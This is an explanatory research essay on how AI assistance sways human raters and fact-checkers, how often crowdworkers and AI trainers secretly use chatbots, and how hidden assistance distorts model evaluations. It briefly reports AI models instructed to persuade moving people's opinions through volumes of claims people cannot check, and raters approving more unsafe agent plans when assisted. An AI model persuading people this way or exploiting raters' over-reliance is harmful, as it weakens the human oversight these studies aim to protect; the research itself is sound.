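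Someone who copies every answer has *q*₁ = 1 and *q*₀ = 0, so she scores exactly *a*, the same as the AI. To beat it, raters have to correct more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones:

(1 − *a*) · *q*₀ > *a* · (1 − *q*₁).

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and raters correct half of its errors. If they also reject more than about one in eighteen of its right answers, they will be less accurate than the AI alone. Telling raters to be more suspicious may raise *q*₀, but it can easily lower *q*₁ enough to reduce overall accuracy.

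### Ten groups of fact-checkers

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments, participants could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or say that it needed no check. For scoring, Jain and colleagues treated every answer except "accurate" as "inaccurate". The correct labels came from separate raters with special training in fact-checking, who voted in groups of three. The participants came from the recruitment platform Prolific and had passed only a filter for general competence.

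The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from demonstrations by skilled fact-checkers. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict among the correctly formatted runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed, between 0.5 and 1.

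The assistant worked in separate steps, so Jain and colleagues could show raters some steps and hide others. They divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different display. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings, before any majority vote.

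| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The "about 45%" can be calculated from the other figures. One caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown.

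Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled, so average accuracy was not significantly better than with no help. Only showing quotes without a verdict raised average accuracy significantly. Quotes improved ratings where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. This split is the main evidence that quotes work better than reasoning and a verdict, because their higher average accuracy could have been due to chance.

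Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered their accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but the drop could have been due to chance. Search results without selected quotes made no difference. Neither did a "debate" display with two full arguments for opposite verdicts, perhaps because it contained twice as much text as any other display and raters stopped reading.

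Raters were misled even though Jain and colleagues had warned them in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes, and again in the display that its verdict could be incorrect. In a further test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on items the AI got wrong than raters without help. Haste doesn't seem to explain the errors, since raters took longer with every kind of display than with none.

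### One claim, shown two ways

A sample screen about vitamin C in strawberries in the paper contains three quotes that show how a verdict can mislead even a careful rater. A scientific review gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries. A health advice page gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg. A US government food database lists strawberries at 58.8 mg per 100 g.

The made-up sentence "A 100-gram serving of fresh strawberries always covers an adult's daily need for vitamin C" is inaccurate, because many servings would fall short according to the first source.

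Suppose the rater first sees the verdict "accurate", with 60% confidence and a short explanation that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. She is conscientious, so she checks both numbers and finds them in the cited sources. Everything she has checked supports the verdict, so she agrees with it. The problem is in the quote that the explanation didn't use, which she had no reason to look for.

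If she sees only the three quotes, she has no answer to confirm. She has to work out how much vitamin C an adult needs and how much the strawberries contain. For the second question she finds two sources that disagree, which makes the word "always" hard to defend. She might still stop at the database figure and get it wrong, but another rater might start with the review, and a majority vote could correct the mistake. When every rater sees the same wrong verdict, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and a majority vote is less likely to correct it.

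Showing only sources also has a weakness, because the AI still chooses them. If its search had missed the scientific review, both displays would have led to the wrong answer.

### Explanations that convince when they are wrong

An earlier, smaller experiment found the same pattern with a weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and had each person judge 20 claims based on Wikipedia that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which gave the correct verdict for 78% of the claims. Others saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

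| What people saw | ChatGPT verdict right | ChatGPT verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

On average, people with the explanation got 74% right and people with the passages 73%, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, and the passages took two and a half. A manager who looked only at average accuracy and the wage bill would choose the explanation, although people who read it misjudged nearly two thirds of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong.

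Showing the explanation together with its source passages didn't clearly help. Accuracy on ChatGPT's mistakes rose from 35% to 43%, but the increase was not significant. People also took as long as they did with the passages alone. Showing arguments for both sides removed most of the over-reliance, but people were less accurate on claims ChatGPT had got right. The passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest.

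People who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often noticed that it contradicted itself, and some of Recchia and colleagues' participants later noticed such contradictions too. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and newer models presumably contradict themselves less often.

Hiding which answer the AI prefers may not be enough either. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, each of the three candidate answers came with a short rationale. When the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked a candidate chose the right one on a set of questions about AI deception, and 16% did on a set about values. Both rates are worse than picking at random. Either the rationales for wrong answers were persuasive, or raters tended to make the same mistakes as the AI.

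Research on persuasion suggests one possible reason detailed explanations work so well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind or win a donation. On political questions, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the experimenters limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made only about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

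The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, as their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied how models instructed to persuade affected people's opinions and donations. A rater checking a fact ought to be harder to mislead, because the question has an answer she can look up. The amount of text also can't fully explain influence in rating work, since the debate display in the Google DeepMind experiment had the most text and no measurable influence. But a rater who sees one long explanation full of specific facts, with no opposing argument, is more like the people in Hackenburg's study.

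### Deciding which items a person should see

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly a difference in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone in experiments where the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54), but did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46). Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

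Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On two of them, identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to copy all the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

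Raters are increasingly in the position of the hotel-review group. The AI fact-checker beat them overall, so giving every rater AI help on every item would probably have been a mistake. Confidence-based routing, which sends people only the items on which the AI has low confidence, did significantly better than the AI alone. It worked because the AI's accuracy dropped steeply as its confidence fell, while human accuracy dropped much less. It also kept raters from wrongly changing the AI's confident answers, most of which were right.

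Jain and colleagues then combined routing with the quotes, the better kind of help. They collected more ratings from people who saw the quotes and used the majority vote on the low-confidence sentences. Accuracy over all the sentences rose to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unassisted raters.

It is unclear how much of that last gain came from the quotes, because the assisted ratings came later, when many of the raters had had more practice. In a third round, with practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. The quotes no longer made a significant difference to the raters' accuracy, and the display with verdict and confidence now significantly reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. So the best display for newcomers may not help experienced raters, and another display may make them less accurate.

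Jain and colleagues also chose their confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it. Two later studies chose thresholds on one set of items and tested them on another. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a mixture of expert knowledge, reading, fact-checking and deception tasks. Routing between GPT-5-mini and people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in that study. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 points below that of people alone or the model alone, whichever was better.

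People could still have improved the results substantially. Shi and colleagues calculate that a perfect router, which would always pick the right answer when either the AI or the person had it, would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. Real routers fell short because they couldn't identify which items to hand over to people. On the three deception datasets used by Xu and colleagues, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence may be unusually informative in fact-checking, because repeated searches that turn up conflicting evidence produce conflicting verdicts and lower the AI's confidence.

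The overall pattern has also held since the shift to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and made small checks themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller group of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

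Unlike in the 2024 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This is compatible with over-reliance, because if the AI is better than the people using it, an explanation that only makes them copy it more often will also raise their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, and the studies that used explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

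### Logs without an answer key

These experiments partly support sanctioned assistance. Jain and colleagues found the over-reliance because they controlled what each group saw and kept one group without help, and they then picked a display that avoided it. Nobody could do the same for a rater who secretly uses a chatbot. But Jain and colleagues also had correct labels for every sentence, which a log doesn't supply.

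A team that ran the same experiment without the labels would still know the AI's verdict on each of the 280 sentences and how often raters in each group agreed with it. The published accuracies give a rough estimate of these agreement rates if every rating is treated as a choice between two answers. Raters without help would agree with the AI about 58% of the time, raters with quotes about 62%, and raters with reasoning and verdict about 74%.

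The team could therefore see that the last display had moved ratings about 15 points towards the AI. Jain and colleagues had labels, so they could split that movement into about 9 points towards right answers and about 6.5 towards wrong ones. Without labels, a manager could take the same log as evidence that the assistant was helping raters or that they had stopped thinking.

The other things that a team can easily record don't reliably show whether assistance has misled raters. In the ChatGPT experiment, people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Their average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between raters could itself be misleading, since showing everyone the same wrong verdict can produce a consensus. A rule like NVIDIA's, which drops the score furthest from the others, might then discard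 the score of the one rater who had checked.

This would matter for safety in the task Shi and colleagues studied, where raters judged whether detailed plans for an AI agent were safe to carry out. Without help, committees of raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. The figure was 81.2% with the three candidate answers, and 84.9% with a display that split the task into parts and filled in many of the answers. Accuracy on safe plans went up. These comparisons too are observational, but a team without labels would have seen only that its raters were approving more plans, which would also happen if the help had only reduced false alarms.

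Ratings made without AI help can't show which version is closer to the truth, so the team also needs some items with trustworthy answers. It needs many of them, because over-reliance shows only on items that the AI gets wrong. Detecting a fall in rater accuracy from 61.5% to 45% on those items takes about 140 independent ratings per group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The AI fact-checker was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences, so a random sample would need about 1,140 ratings per group to include 140 on sentences it got wrong. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, the sample would need 7,000 per group.

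Jain and colleagues expect correct labels to become harder to get as AI systems improve, and say that there may already be areas, such as moral reasoning, with no good way to establish them. An answer key may not make sense for subjective tasks, where a suggested label can shift an opinion that was never right or wrong.

A cheaper option is to deliberately show raters a wrong verdict on items with known answers. The team can then control how many AI mistakes each rater sees, even if such mistakes are rare in normal work, and can repeat the test as raters gain experience. The less the planted mistakes resemble the AI's own, the less reliable the result. If the planted ones are easier to spot, raters will appear more careful than they are.

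## How common covert chatbot use is

Private chatbot use leaves no log, so researchers estimate it from the text workers submit or by asking them. In 2026, a few people who train AI systems also described the practice anonymously to journalists. These sources differ on how common it is, and very little of the evidence comes from people who score or rank replies.

### Two experiments with medical abstracts

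The best-known estimates come from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Around 1 June 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, which they estimated would take four minutes. The task is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so it probably attracts more chatbot use than most. They also chose it because a 2019 experiment had used the same 16 abstracts, which gave them summaries written before ChatGPT existed.

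The researchers gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and had it summarise each of the 16 abstracts 20 times. They then trained a small language model to distinguish these 320 machine-written summaries from human writing, using the original abstracts and 128 of the old human summaries as examples. The classifier was right 99% of the time on texts not used in training, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were also new to it. General detectors did worse. GPTZero, a widely used one, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

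The classifier gives each text a probability of being machine-written, so the estimated share of machine-written summaries depends on the cut-off. Of the 46 summaries that 44 workers submitted, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%, which gives the published range of 33 to 46%. The small sample adds further uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is 31 to 61% for the 50% cut-off and 20 to 45% for the 98% cut-off.

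The web page also recorded what workers typed and pasted, data the classifier did not have. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and at the strict cut-off the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Many workers pasted passages from the abstract itself, so pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore looked for pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of these 13. A chatbot is the most likely source of such text, although a worker might also write a summary in another program and paste it in.

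A month later, on 3 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform mainly for research studies, again giving the 161 workers no instructions about LLMs. The classifier scored 33.3% of the summaries above 50%, with a confidence interval of 26 to 40%. It flagged 55% of the summaries in which workers had pasted something and 9% of the rest. On Prolific, 53% of workers pasted something, compared with 89% on Mechanical Turk. Three weeks later, the team ran a larger experiment on ways of preventing LLM use. The estimate was 27.6% among workers who were neither asked to avoid LLMs nor hindered from using them. All these figures are compatible with a true share of about a third, and the samples are too small to show whether the two platforms differed.

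### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The share of flagged texts is not yet the share of AI-written texts, because the classifier misses some of those and flags some that people wrote. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Together they determine how many texts it flags:

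flagged share = true share × TPR + (1 − true share) × FPR.

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose workers submit 1,000 summaries, a chatbot wrote 300 of them, and the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. It flags 270 of the 300 chatbot summaries and 70 of the other 700, or 34% of the total. The formula gives the correct share, since (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30. But it corrects only the total and can't identify which 70 of the 340 flagged summaries workers wrote themselves.

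On Prolific, this correction raised the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%. Averaging the classifier's probabilities, after calibrating them, gave 35.2%.

The corrected figure depends on the two error rates, which Veselovsky and colleagues had to estimate on texts that came straight from a model. Chatbot drafts are harder to detect once a worker has rewritten them, so if many workers did this, the real true positive rate was lower than estimated and the true share was higher. The classifier also flagged 9% of the summaries that were not pasted, which suggests that the corrected figure is too high, although the writers of these summaries may have retyped a chatbot's text by hand. If all of these were false alarms and the classifier missed nothing, the true share would be (33.3 − 9) / (100 − 9), or about 27%.

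With a poor detector, the correction changes the result much more. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models whether answers to open-ended survey questions were AI-written. Four of their seven surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged there was presumably a false alarm. The last column of the table applies the formula to their averages, assuming the detector catches every AI-written answer. If it misses some, the true share is higher.

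| Detector | Flagged, 2021 surveys | Flagged, 2023–24 surveys | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

The figures for the later surveys differ by 25 points before correction and 12 after. Anyone who used GPT-4 without checking it on old answers would have concluded that a chatbot wrote more than half of the new answers.

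Correcting for false positives can also fail. In a 2023 survey about energy, where answers averaged 14 words, GPT-4 flagged 32% as AI-written and GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49%. GPT-4's average false positive rate on the 2021 surveys was 42%, so the formula gives an impossible negative share of AI-written answers. The 2021 answers were about twice as long and dealt with other subjects, and an error rate measured on one kind of text evidently doesn't apply to another. The EPFL team largely avoided this problem because its old and new summaries were of the same abstracts.

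Zhang and colleagues also had LLMs answer the survey questions, then looked for workers' answers that closely resembled the LLMs' answers. At the strictest setting, this flagged 0.16% of the answers from 2021 and 2.1% of the later ones. The method raises few false alarms, but it finds only answers that stay close to a chatbot's own wording, so the 2.1% should be read as a minimum.

### Fuller summaries that resemble each other

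Veselovsky and colleagues also compared the content of the Prolific summaries. For the 2019 experiment, researchers had identified keywords that carry each abstract's essential information, and had found that the share of them a summary keeps is closely related to how people judge its quality. Summaries that the classifier flagged kept 40.1% of the keywords, and the others kept 31.2%. The result was similar when the team identified LLM use by workers' own admissions or by obvious traces of ChatGPT, so it doesn't depend on the classifier. Differences between the workers may still explain it, because the study didn't randomly assign them to use a chatbot.

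The flagged summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of text similarity, compared with 27.1% for the rest. A second measure, which compares meaning more than exact wording, also showed a difference. The method could account for part of this, because the flagged texts will be alike if the classifier identifies ChatGPT by its uniform style.

A company that wanted good summaries would have had little reason to object, and a keyword-based quality check would have favoured workers who used a chatbot. But the 2019 experiment was meant to find out what information people drop when they retell something, so chatbot use would have ruined its data.

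### From summaries to scores

All of these workers were doing writing tasks, so the EPFL estimates don't measure how often people use a chatbot to rank two replies or give a score. There seems to be no published measurement of that. When an answer is only a number, such as −2, a classifier has no writing style to examine. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) studies tasks in which workers submit only labels, but the LLM labels in its experiments came from five models that the researchers ran themselves. Such data can test a detection method but can't show how many workers cheat, or how many use a chatbot in good faith.

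Much of a rater's time goes into reading, so a chatbot could save time even when the rater only has to click on a number. The conversations in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference were longer on average than the medical abstracts in the EPFL task, and raters also had to read two replies. Pasting all of that into a chatbot and asking which reply is better could save more time than using a chatbot did on the EPFL task. NVIDIA's raters also had to write a short justification, which a detector can examine, but GPT-4's failure on 14-word survey answers suggests that the justification may not be enough to detect chatbot use.

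Veselovsky and colleagues expected chatbot use to spread to other kinds of work, including multiple-choice questions and image labelling. They argued that crowdworkers are often good with technology and that many relied on plug-ins and web services to work faster before LLMs existed.

### What workers report

Most newer figures come from asking workers. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker twice. Reported use did not change between surveys, but workers on Mechanical Turk reported using generative AI much more often than those on the other platforms. Different rules may be one reason. *Crowdsourcing or AI Sourcing*, an opinion article about data annotation, notes that Prolific asks its workers not to use LLMs. A rate measured on one platform is a poor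 estimate of the rate on another, and probably a worse one for firms that recruit AI trainers under contract.

Prolific workers report modest use. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of around 800 of them, in which about two thirds said they had never used an LLM to help answer open-ended questions. About a quarter sometimes used one for help with writing, and fewer than 10% did so very often. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,201 Prolific participants in Germany. 73% said they used no AI in their work on the platform, and most of the others used it only for small language corrections. Only 6% said they used it to write answers or to choose multiple-choice options. Choosing an option is much closer to rating than summarising is, but the 6% figure combines it with writing answers.

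Self-reports probably understate covert use. In the EPFL prevention experiment, 15.8% of workers who faced no request or obstacle admitted to using an LLM on the task, while the classifier estimated that 27.6% had used one. Among workers who were directly asked not to use an LLM but faced no obstacle, only 3.0% admitted it, while the classifier's estimate was 24.0%. A request may therefore reduce admissions more than it reduces use. If the German participants under-reported by the same factor as the first group, their true rate would be about 10% instead of 6%, and if they under-reported by the same factor as the second, it would be 48%. Neither factor is reliable, because each group had only about 80 people and the second had just two or three admissions. But the gap between 10% and 48% shows that a low self-reported rate is weak evidence of low use on a platform that asks workers not to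 use AI.

A list experiment gives workers more privacy. A respondent reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true for her, so nobody can tell which ones she means. Some respondents get an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. If the average is 2.00 without the statement and 2.15 with it, the estimate is 15%.

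Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method with about 2,000 Prolific participants in July 2026 and asked another 504 directly. They conclude that AI-assisted submissions are rare and that researchers routinely approve them. The sensitive statement was about ever having used an AI tool to help complete a study on Prolific, so it covers both permitted and forbidden use and counts a single use the same as daily use.

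These results don't contradict the 2023 estimate of a third. The EPFL workers had a laborious writing task and no rule about LLMs, while most workers in the survey by Christoforou and colleagues said they usually complete surveys. A person who doesn't use a chatbot for a five-minute questionnaire may still want one for a medical abstract.

### What researchers notice

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly from language technology and related engineering fields, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that an LLM had written. Their projects overlap with raters' work, since 58 of the 100 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs and 38 to produce training data.

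The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed any LLM use, whether in one answer or in thousands, not the share of answers that involved it. Researchers who missed such use are not counted. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. As Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge, the sample may overstate the problem, because researchers who had encountered it had more reason to take part.

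Most of the 44 researchers relied on impressions to spot chatbot use: 28 cited an AI-like style and 28 cited unusually fast work. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool, which is the most solid evidence in the survey, and only five had used automatic detectors. After finding such answers, 25 researchers excluded them and 12 kept them with a label, though some handled different cases differently. Six included them without special treatment, so even chatbot text that someone has noticed can end up in a dataset as human writing. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in part of it.

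### Accounts from AI trainers

Contractors who train commercial chatbots do work that is much more like rating than the work of crowdworkers who summarise abstracts. Most of the evidence on these contractors' chatbot use comes from anonymous interviews, which can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) that contractors had lost their places on OpenAI projects for using AI. On one such project, contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, including for excessive flattery. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors from various OpenAI projects. Two knew of people dismissed for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time".

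Mercor, a company that had employed two of Cox's sources, confirmed that its contracts prohibit using LLMs for projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. It is much less clear how many people have done so. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could mean 1% or 20%. One of the documents mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, so even a small percentage would be a lot of people.

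Cox also quotes rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation, to review work or write feedback. They also may not use detection tools such as GPTZero, because the company considers them unreliable. The false alarms that Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-4 give some support to that decision. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

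The signs they look for include repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Repeated words and punctuation can reveal only copied text, so the dismissals are better evidence of copied text than of copied judgements.

In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews with several AI trainers under false names, which HuffPost Greece then reported on. "Alice" said that chatbot use was widespread, even though every company she had worked for had clear rules about it and was visibly trying to catch people. She didn't think the companies could stop it, because only careless users get caught. People who know the usual signs of AI text can avoid them, so counts of detected cases will miss many of the more skilful users.

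"Bob" had used AI against the rules as a trainer before he got a job that included catching others who did so. Monitoring software captured workers' screens at random moments, and he sometimes saw a chatbot in another browser tab or a desktop folder with a revealing name. He said management's attitude ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

These accounts can show that covert chatbot use happens on AI training projects despite explicit bans, and how it happens, but not how common it is. Journalists were looking for people who had used AI or seen others do it, so contractors who had done neither would have had nothing to report.

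### Why workers turn to a chatbot

Workers paid by the piece earn more per hour when they work faster. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a dollar per summary, or 15 dollars an hour at four minutes each and 30 dollars at two. On Prolific, workers who admitted to using an LLM finished in 21.9% less time than the others. At a fixed price per summary, that would raise their hourly pay by 28%.

Many of these workers have little money. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes UK job ads in which the AI training platform Outlier offered less than the legal minimum wage of £12.21 an hour. According to the ads, rates might be lower still during onboarding and "project overtime phases". If overtime includes work beyond the time allowed for a task, slow readers are paid least for the hardest items, and a chatbot that summarizes long conversations helps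 them finish in time. "Alice" told New Scientist that companies that want good data should offer good contracts, and complained of starvation wages and projects that end without notice.

Low pay can't be the only reason, though. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reports that some assignments paid more than $50 an hour. One contractor who used AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, and said they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

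Fear of making mistakes is another motive, and it can affect conscientious workers more than careless ones. Chinese platforms and companies often pay data labellers only after checking that their work meets a set standard, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. A worker whose labels fail the check is not paid. Where a company pays on submission but removes people whose quality scores fall, a worker can lose the job over a few mistakes. In both cases, using a chatbot can seem like an easy way to reduce the risk, as long as no one finds out.

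In the survey that Stanford Graduate School of Business described, the most common reason for using AI was needing help to express one's thoughts. Such help presumably matters more to raters who have to explain their scores in a second language.

In the EPFL prevention experiment, workers who often used LLMs in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use one for the task, and younger workers were slightly more likely to do so than older ones. Knowing that researchers were tracking ChatGPT use on such platforms made no significant difference.

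### From checking work to replacing it

A third trainer in the New Scientist interviews, "Carol", began by having a chatbot check her finished work against the project guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income and wanted to be sure she had made no mistakes. After that, she said, it became easier to run everything through an LLM. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she now uses one LLM to help write the scenario and another to help produce the accompanying files. She feels somewhat guilty about it.

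The same thing could happen with ratings, where the change would be harder to notice. A rater might give a pair of replies −2, meaning that the first is better, and ask a chatbot whether this follows the guidelines. The chatbot can't answer without comparing the replies itself. If it answers that the second reply is more accurate and that +1 would fit better, she might look again, find this plausible and change her score. The Google DeepMind experiments with fact-checkers suggest that she might well do so even if the chatbot is wrong, since raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict moved towards that verdict whether it was right or wrong.

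After a few corrections of this kind, she starts asking the chatbot before she decides, which saves her from changing the score afterwards. Later she reads the replies closely only when the chatbot's answer looks odd. She never decides to hand over the job, and she may still think of the chatbot as a way to catch her mistakes. If a survey asks whether she has used AI in her work, her honest answer is yes from the first week to the last, even though the scores go from being mostly her own to mostly the chatbot's over that time.

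## What is lost when nobody knows which ratings were assisted

A rater who has gone from checking her scores with a chatbot to taking them from it still submits a number between −3 and +3, and the developer still stores it as a person's judgement. The number may even be a good one. The argument that something is lost all the same has four premises:

1. Later steps in the pipeline treat ratings as human evidence that is independent of the models.
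2. Covert assistance makes an unknown share of the ratings depend on a model.
3. The ratings alone don't reveal how large that share is.
4. Training amplifies consistent errors more than random ones, and errors copied from a chatbot tend to be consistent.

If all of this is true, a developer can evaluate a model against its own judgments and train it on its own mistakes, while believing that people have checked both the evaluation and the training data. This can happen even if chatbots are good raters.

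### Three measurements that go wrong

The numbers in these three illustrations are invented, apart from two averages in the first.

Suppose a company compares two models by their average human rating on a seven-point scale. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment on summaries, critiques lowered the average from 5.6 to 4.9. Assume that secret chatbot use has the same effect, and that the two models are equally good, so each averages 5.6 with unassisted raters and 4.9 with assisted ones. Raters secretly use a chatbot for 10% of model A's ratings and 60% of model B's. The averages are then

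A: 0.90 × 5.6 + 0.10 × 4.9 = 5.53

B: 0.40 × 5.6 + 0.60 × 4.9 = 5.18.

Model A looks 0.35 points better only because of how the raters worked. If the company had a record of which ratings were assisted, it could compare only the unassisted ones and see that the models are level.

The gap equals the difference between the two shares times the effect of assistance (0.5 × 0.7), so it disappears if the hidden share is the same for both models. The shares are probably the same when the same raters see both models' replies side by side, but they may differ when companies compare averages from different months, contractors or platforms. Xu and Malkin estimated in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) that under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used an LLM in surveys about drones and privacy. The share can also depend on the models themselves. If B writes longer replies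 and raters use a chatbot when there is a lot to read, B's ratings will contain more of the chatbot's opinions.

In the second illustration, the company wants to know whether an AI judge can stand in for people, so it counts how often the judge's verdicts match human labels. Assume that raters who work alone agree with the judge on 70% of items. Assume also that 30% of the "human" labels are copies of the judge's own verdicts, and that raters copy on easy and hard items alike. The copies match every time, so measured agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79. In general, if *c* is the share of copied labels and *a* the true agreement,

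measured agreement = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

The company knows only the measured agreement of 79%. That figure also fits a true agreement of 58% with half the labels copied, since 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.79, or a true agreement of 50% with 58% of the labels copied. If the verdicts are "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and both are equally common, a judge that tossed a coin would also reach 50% agreement.

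The third illustration concerns a method meant to protect against AI errors. A company has an AI judge rate all its answers, and has people rate a random subset without AI help, called an unassisted audit sample. It then uses the difference between the two on the audit sample to correct the AI's figure for everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this for scientists who have plenty of cheap machine predictions and few trusted measurements. For an average, their estimate is

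(1/*N*) Σ *f*(X̃ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

Here *f* is the AI's rating, the X̃ᵢ are the *N* answers that only the AI has rated, the Xᵢ are the *n* answers in the audit sample, and the Yᵢ are people's ratings of the audit answers. The first term is the AI's average rating of the *N* answers. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average amount by which the AI rates the audit answers higher than people do.

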